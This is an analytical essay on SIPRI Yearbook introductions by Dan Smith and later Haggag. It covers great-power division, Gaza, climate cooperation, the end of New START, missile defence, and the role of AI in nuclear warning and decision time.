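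Smith argued that consensus in the UN Security Council matters for peace everywhere. He returned to the explanation in the *Human Security Report* and stressed its point that the UN could do more to mediate and keep the peace once the Council's permanent members stopped blocking one another after the cold war. If so, disagreement in the Council over Ukraine also makes it harder to end wars in Sudan or Myanmar. The last major war that the parties had largely ended by agreement was Colombia's, in 2016.

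Colombia reached a peace agreement two years after Russia seized Crimea, so a divided Security Council does not prevent every settlement. Smith also described other obstacles to peace in former colonies, including arbitrary borders, weak institutions and economies dependent on raw materials. But these problems existed in the 1990s too, when the number of wars was falling, so they explain why wars are hard to end better than they explain why peacemaking became less successful. Division among the great powers remains a plausible part of the explanation for that change.

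### Gaza and double standards

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel, killed civilians and took hostages. Smith condemned the attack for thoroughly violating international humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war. He argued that the denial of Palestinian rights and statehood was a fundamental part of the conflict, and that governments had ignored the danger. Shortly before the attack, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the Middle East was quieter than it had been in two decades. Israel's government had assumed that it could control Hamas and, according to press reports, had supported the group to weaken rival Palestinian leaders.

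Smith judged that Israel's response far exceeded what was proportionate and had begun to look like revenge. He wrote that more than half of Gaza's buildings had been destroyed by the end of January 2024, but the BBC analysis he cited counted damaged buildings as well as destroyed ones. He also based his judgement on the destruction of health facilities and the refusal of access for aid. He was more careful about genocide, which South Africa accused Israel of committing in a case at the International Court of Justice. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a people, and Smith thought the court might not find enough evidence of that intention. He added that such a ruling would not excuse other violations.

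Many Western leaders had condemned Russia's destruction of Ukrainian cities but did not judge Israel's conduct as clearly. Smith regarded this double standard as a danger to the UN, which can do little unless its members broadly agree on what its norms require. A state acting in self-defence must still protect civilians, because the law on how a state fights is separate from the law on whether it may go to war. A defender of those leaders therefore could not answer Smith's charge about Gaza by pointing out that Russia started a war of aggression while Israel was responding to an attack.

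The effects of the double standards are harder to establish. In the 2025 edition, Smith wrote that they had emboldened governments that object to general norms. He gave no example of a government that would otherwise have obeyed those norms, and Russia invaded Ukraine before the war in Gaza began. Older Western violations may have made Russia's actions easier to defend abroad, as Kenya's criticism suggests, but that would not mean they caused the invasion.

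### Cooperation and the national interest

Smith ended his introduction to the 2024 edition by arguing against Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist theorist of international relations. Morgenthau held that international politics is a struggle for power and that states pursue "interest defined as power". Smith replied that power is of little use if the biosphere, the part of the Earth that supports life, stops supporting people. He concluded that preserving the biosphere is a "core national interest" and that security now depends on cooperation because no country can preserve the biosphere alone.

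Smith rejects Morgenthau's view that interest should be defined as power, but he still asks leaders to serve the national interest, whose content he changes. Morgenthau allowed that this content varies with political and cultural circumstances, so a realist could accept much of Smith's argument. Smith also does not refute the claim that politics is a struggle for power. He concedes that virtually all leaders of great and middle powers have behaved that way, and argues that they should stop.

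A shared interest may also fail to produce cooperation. Suppose a country that suffers 1 per cent of the world's climate damage spends $1 billion on emission cuts that prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide. The world gains $9 billion, but the country saves itself only $100 million, so it loses $900 million overall. It would do better to let others pay. Judging by Smith's figures, this temptation seems strong. By early 2024 governments had contributed about $661 million to a new fund for countries harmed by climate change, while extreme weather attributed to climate change had cost an average of $143 billion a year between 2000 and 2019.

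In the 2025 edition, Smith called cooperation "the new realism" and cited Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Axelrod had run computer tournaments of a repeated game in which each of two players can gain by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. The most successful program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Self-interested players can thus learn to cooperate without a government if they expect to meet again and can punish cheating. These conditions are harder to meet on climate change. There are nearly 200 states, much of the damage comes later, and a state that punished a polluter by polluting more would also harm everyone else. Axelrod's work supports Smith's belief that cooperation can be realistic, but cooperation on climate change also requires a penalty that hurts mainly the cheater, such as a tariff.

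Smith hoped that governments might develop a habit of cooperation by working together on problems such as climate change, pandemics and shipping safety. He did not expect this to settle the dispute over Taiwan.

### Trump's return and the smaller powers

In the 2022 edition, Smith warned that NATO's future would be uncertain if Trump won the 2024 election. The 2025 edition describes the first weeks after Trump's victory. Trump imposed, lifted and raised tariffs in quick succession. He laid claim to Greenland, the Panama Canal and, perhaps less seriously, Canada, and proposed to take over Gaza and expel its Palestinian population. His administration refused to back two UN resolutions condemning Russia's invasion. It also suspended thousands of staff at the US aid agency, and Smith worried that the cuts would endanger the peace in Colombia. Smith did not expect all these policies to last, but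 thought some would be hard for a later president to undo.

Smith concluded that, as in Trump's first term, none of the three great powers was committed to upholding the world order. He called the United States under Trump "profoundly disaffected" and thought all three wanted to escape the rules when these were inconvenient. The comparison with Trump's first term implies that Biden's administration had been more committed. Yet a year earlier Smith had criticised that administration for bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen without Security Council authorisation. The Houthis were attacking ships in the Red Sea, and the United States and Britain claimed self-defence, which does not require authorisation. Commitment to the order is evidently a matter of degree, but Smith's conclusion puts Russia's war of conquest in the same category as much less serious conduct.

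Smith argued that if the great powers would not uphold the rules, small and medium powers had the greater interest in doing so. Each could follow a great power, but many would then have to sacrifice priorities such as climate action or the rule of law. He preferred coalitions of like-minded governments formed around particular issues. In the 2022 edition he had hoped for one large coalition of states, international organisations and civil society behind a broad UN programme. The newer proposal requires less agreement, because governments can work together on one problem while they disagree about others. It also avoids the need for universal consensus, under which a few governments can block everyone else.

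His main example does not fit the proposal well. He suggested that if China and the European Union agreed on radical emission cuts, other countries would join them and the goal of keeping warming below 2°C would start to become realistic. But China is one of the great powers he had just described as unwilling to be bound by rules. A year earlier he had said that climate negotiations could not succeed unless China and the United States cooperated.

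The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a better test of what smaller states can do by themselves, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Smith accepted this limit and wrote that only the three great powers could resume large reductions in nuclear weapons.

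## Cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence and the nuclear arms race

### Technology in the introductions

Smith gives artificial intelligence (AI) a prominent place in his introduction to the 2025 edition. His introductions to the 2023 and 2024 editions do not discuss AI, autonomous weapons or cyber operations, though the first mentions Chinese drones sold to Russia and the second mentions United Nations papers on the digital future. SIPRI's summaries of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 introductions do not mention AI or cyber capabilities, but summaries of a few paragraphs can omit passing mentions. In the 2019 summary, Smith named missile defence and a proposed US Space Force as parts of the American build-up.

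The institute had taken up the subject earlier. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2019* lists a workshop in Sri Lanka that February on machine learning, strategic stability and nuclear risk, and the 2024 Yearbook has a chapter on governing AI, cyberspace and outer space. Smith's silence in 2024 probably reflects his theme of world order, since he said little in that introduction about any weapons technology.

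Cyber capabilities get less attention than AI even in the 2025 edition. Smith named cyberspace as a field of military competition but listed its regulation among the problems the chapter would leave aside. In an interview with forumZFD, a German peace organisation, he argued that no government could manage alone, however sophisticated its cyber infrastructure. He made the same case for cooperation on climate change.

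### The end of nuclear reductions

The 2025 edition appeared 80 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Smith's introduction focused on nuclear weapons. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 64,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,240 at the start of 2025. He argued that this long decline was coming to an end.

The total number of warheads includes retired ones awaiting dismantlement, so it can fall while the number available for use rises. Between 2024 and 2025, China and India together added an estimated 108 warheads to their military stockpiles, about 1 per cent of the world's stockpile. States retired and dismantled more than that in the same period. One year's increase of this size is weak evidence of a new trend, but China's plans strengthen it. Smith reported in the 2023 edition that China might go from 410 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, an increase of about 90 a year.

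The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was also about to expire. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's forces. It entered into force in 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. In *International stability and human security in 2019*, Smith described uncertainty about whether the two governments would extend it. They did so only in early 2021, days after Joe Biden took office. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits.

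Russia also formally left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe that year, having stopped implementing it in 2007, and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty, while promising not to test first. In the 2024 edition, Smith warned that arms control as a whole, which began with a partial test ban in 1963, might be ending. He held Russia responsible for most of the damage in 2023 but called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 the "fateful first step".

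By early 2025 Smith saw no sign that either the United States or Russia wanted to renew or replace New START. Donald Trump had long considered it one-sided and wanted China to join any new agreement. Smith saw some merit in including China while its arsenal was growing, but expected three-way talks to be much harder. The United States would not want China and Russia to have a much larger combined arsenal than its own. China and Russia would refuse to be counted as one, and neither would accept a US arsenal much larger than its own.

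No number of warheads above zero would satisfy all three countries if the United States insisted on as many as China and Russia combined, while each of them insisted on as many as the United States. If the United States had 1,000, the other two would want 1,000 each, and the United States would then want 2,000. A deal would therefore require someone to give way. If the United States dropped its demand, 1,000 warheads each would satisfy China and Russia, but the United States would have only half as many as the other two combined. All three could also compromise, for example with 1,000 American warheads and 700 each for China and Russia. Each of those two would then have 70 per cent of the American total, and the United States would have about 71 per cent of their combined total.

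Smith found a precedent for unequal limits in the naval treaty of 1922. It allowed Britain and the United States about 500,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy about 200,000 each. He thought the parallel was limited because the five countries had just won a war together. The treaty's later history is also discouraging, since Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

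Other countries' arsenals would further complicate the count. Russia might want to count British and French weapons on the American side, and China might ask about India's, which would bring in Pakistan. Smith also pointed to debates in Europe, the Middle East and North East Asia about acquiring nuclear weapons. But he noted that only India, Pakistan and North Korea had done so since the cold war, far fewer countries than people had feared in the 1970s.

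### Missile defence and hidden submarines

Smith expected the new arms race to depend more on the quality of weapons than on their number. It would take place in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans, and it would be harder to tell who was ahead than in the cold war. He concluded that the largely numerical formulas of arms control would no longer suffice.

Limits on warheads are still useful because they limit how much destruction a war could cause. Limits on technology also have precedents: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences, and the INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles. Checking compliance is the harder problem, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software a command centre uses, which a government can change overnight.

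Missile defence shows how a technology can upset deterrence without adding warheads. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after being attacked. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them. If the attacker's defences can intercept 60 warheads, they would be of little use against all 500 but might stop the remaining 50, leaving the country unable to retaliate. A defence that its owner considers modest can therefore alarm a rival, who may respond with more missiles, decoys or weapons that fly around it.

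US policy had moved in the direction that would cause such alarm. Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet missiles in 1983, but the technology did not exist. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration valued missile defence mainly against smaller arsenals, such as North Korea's, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter China and Russia. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield, which he later called the Golden Dome, against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". Smith cautioned that no real attack by long-range missiles had tested such defences, and that some claims for them were ambitious.

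Smith wrote that an effective shield would free its owner from deterrence, but also that starting a nuclear war would be self-destructive even if missile defence improved. Both claims can be true if "effective" means nearly perfect, since a few warheads that got through would destroy several cities. With any defence likely to be built soon, the greater danger is that a rival will act out of fear of an attack.

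Smith's other example was the use of quantum sensors to find submarines. Nuclear-powered submarines can hide in the open ocean, so a country that keeps some at sea can expect to be able to retaliate whatever happens to its bases. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms and other very small systems to measure things like magnetic fields very precisely. If they made submarines easier to find, the country would be less sure that it could retaliate.

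The evidence for this is thin. Smith worded the claim conditionally and cited an article in the magazine *Popular Mechanics*. Better sensors would also add limited range, because a submarine's magnetic field fades with roughly the cube of the distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect it only about ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise may reduce that gain. An attacker would also have to find every submarine on patrol and destroy them all at about the same time. Britain would have most to fear from a breakthrough, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, whereas Russia and the United States also have land-based missiles and bombers.

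### Artificial intelligence and the time to decide

Smith expected states to compete for an advantage in AI for both attack and defence. He based his assessment on AI's capacity to process huge amounts of data quickly, which could reduce or increase nuclear risk depending on how governments used it.

Smith included better monitoring of arms control agreements among the benefits. Software can compare thousands of satellite images and flag a new silo or an unusual convoy much faster than analysts can. But the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Inspectors established that under New START by visiting bases, and faster image analysis would not replace those visits.

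Smith warned that new technologies would speed up decisions in a crisis, leaving governments less time to notice a misunderstanding or a technical fault. An unplanned war could start as a result. He considered this more likely than a deliberate attack, since he saw no credible circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be rational.

AI reduces the time leaders have to think only if governments use its speed to act sooner, or if each fears that its rival will. A missile fired from one continent to another takes about 30 minutes, whatever computers the defender has. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to one, leaders would gain nine minutes to think. Smith did not spell this out, but the hostility he described between the great powers makes either response plausible.

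Smith gave the example of a false alarm in September 1983. Soviet air defences had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when his screen showed five missiles coming from the United States. He did not fully trust the early-warning software, and he thought it illogical for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He treated the warning as false, and it was. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors might have ordered retaliation, though Smith acknowledged that nobody can know.

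Petrov's caution was also statistically sound. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real, even if the system never missed an attack. The small number of missiles reported made a real attack even less likely, because a country that struck first would want to destroy as many of its enemy's weapons as possible.

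Smith asked whether a future Petrov would have the time and opportunity to decide, or any place in the process. The case supports his concern about inadvertent war, but its implications for AI are less clear. The faulty system in 1983 was conventional, and a better system might not have raised the alarm. Programmers could also build Petrov's reasoning into software. Another officer might have followed procedure and reported an attack.

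A better reason to want a human check is that developers would have to train and test an AI warning system largely on simulations, because no country has ever faced a large nuclear attack. Nobody could be sure how the system would handle an event that its developers had not imagined. However, a reliable system can also weaken the human check. Petrov doubted his software, but an officer who had seen a system give the right answer for years would be less likely to doubt it when it was wrong.

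In his passage on AI, Smith cited two SIPRI studies, a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh. The 2020 report treated AI as a possible source of both stability and instability, and the subtitle of the 2024 paper contrasts "technological promises" with "practical realities". Smith's warning about "careless adoption" is consistent with both studies and narrower than a claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely in general.

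Smith did not mention the most relevant diplomatic step so far, the agreement between Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can find common ground on AI even without a treaty. But it did not include Russia and has no means of verification. It also concerns only the final decision, so a president with five minutes to respond to a computer's warning would still formally be in control. It would not have covered the software on Petrov's screen, which supplied information for a human to act on.

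Smith wrote throughout about how armed forces might use AI. He did not discuss whether AI systems might escape human control, so it would be wrong to cite his chapter as a warning about that. The phrase "doomsday scenarios", which some press reports attribute to the introduction, does not appear in it. The closest passage is on inadvertent war, where Smith imagined a technical glitch made worse by human error and mutual suspicion.

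### Smith's remedies

Smith proposed two approaches. The first was to take Trump at his word when he said repeatedly, in his first weeks back in office, that he wanted nuclear reductions with China and Russia. Smith conceded that Trump might fail, might not mean it or might offer terms that China and Russia could not accept, but he did not want to dismiss the possibility.

The second was to rebuild public understanding. People who grew up between the 1950s and the 1980s had lived with the fear of nuclear war, while later generations had good reason to worry less. Smith wanted the public to recognise that nuclear weapons do not provide security, and more diplomats to be trained in arms control. They could begin with small steps such as hotlines, greater transparency, zones free of nuclear weapons, and promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, known as no first use.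 An informed public could then press the great powers to reduce their arsenals.

Governments have been reluctant to take even some of these steps. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", yet in the 2023 edition Smith noted that only China among them had a policy of no first use. Biden had said as a candidate that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one. In October 2022 his administration rejected both that position and no first use, because other countries had non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. The new technologies that Smith described in 2025 would tend to strengthen this objection.

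No first use would also do little about a false alarm. Soviet commanders who believed the warning on Petrov's screen would have thought they were retaliating, which their promise allowed. The policy might still help indirectly, because if both sides believed each other's promises, officers would be more willing to doubt a warning and governments could keep fewer missiles ready for immediate launch. A hotline addresses the problem more directly, if leaders have time to use it and trust the answer they get.

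None of the measures that Smith listed deals specifically with AI. He asked whether people would keep a place in nuclear decisions but did not propose a rule to require it. A commitment by all nuclear-armed states to keep people in charge of both warning systems and the order to launch would have followed naturally from his argument.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Smith had expected. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption and the future of peace*, wrote that no agreed limits remained on the arsenals of any of the recognised nuclear powers. He stressed that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges had also ended. Over time, the United States and Russia would know less about each other's forces and be more likely to plan for the worst. Britain and France had also announced that they would publish less about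 their weapons.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded to the expiry by calling for new multilateral talks on nuclear arms control and strategic stability. This kept open the possibility that Smith had refused to rule out. But Trump had also ordered US nuclear tests to resume after American officials accused China of testing secretly, and his order put one of the few remaining restraints at risk.

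Technology is more prominent in Haggag's introduction than in any of Smith's last three. Smith had considered what AI might do in a future nuclear crisis, whereas Haggag began with weapons already in use. More than 90 countries and 65 armed groups now operate drones or other uncrewed vehicles. Armed forces use AI to find targets and plan operations, and Haggag cited Israel's use of it in Gaza, where it greatly increased the number of targets the army could identify. He argued that this had sped up the fighting and reduced human oversight, a concern close to the one Smith had about nuclear weapons.

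Haggag also described AI as an aid to killing or capturing leaders. His examples were the US operation in January 2026 to seize Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the killing of Iranian leaders and scientists, and Israel's 2024 attack on Hezbollah with exploding pagers. The last example fits poorly because Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers, and Haggag gave no evidence that AI played an important part in the attack.

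His main concern about stability was that new conventional weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. Accurate long-range missiles and cheap drones can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces without carrying nuclear warheads. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack Russian strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, in what it called Operation Spider's Web. A country with such bombers might fear losing its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first. The operation shows that the threat is real, but also that such an attack need not lead to nuclear war, since Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia had many other weapons to retaliate with, however, and a country with a small arsenal might react differently.

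Smith expected better missile defences to encourage states to find ways around them, and the use of drones in regional wars supports this. Haggag noted that when India fought Pakistan, and when Iran fought Israel and the United States, attackers combined drones with large numbers of missiles to overwhelm defences. Intercepting a long-range nuclear missile is a different task, however.

Haggag went further than Smith on cyber operations. He described attacks on networks that serve hospitals, banks and transport, and observed that armed forces increasingly depend on commercial satellites and data centres. This dependence makes civilian systems military targets. Neither examined what may be the most dangerous case for nuclear stability, an intrusion into an early-warning network. Such an intrusion could cause a false alarm, and even the suspicion of one could lead officers to disbelieve a true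 warning.

Haggag proposed research questions more than policies. He asked how negotiators could include China and perhaps Britain and France, how they could balance different kinds of arsenals, and whether new technologies could help verify an agreement. He also suggested limits on conventional missiles, whose number, range and payload governments could in principle restrict. These limits would be easier to verify than any limit on military software because missiles can be counted.
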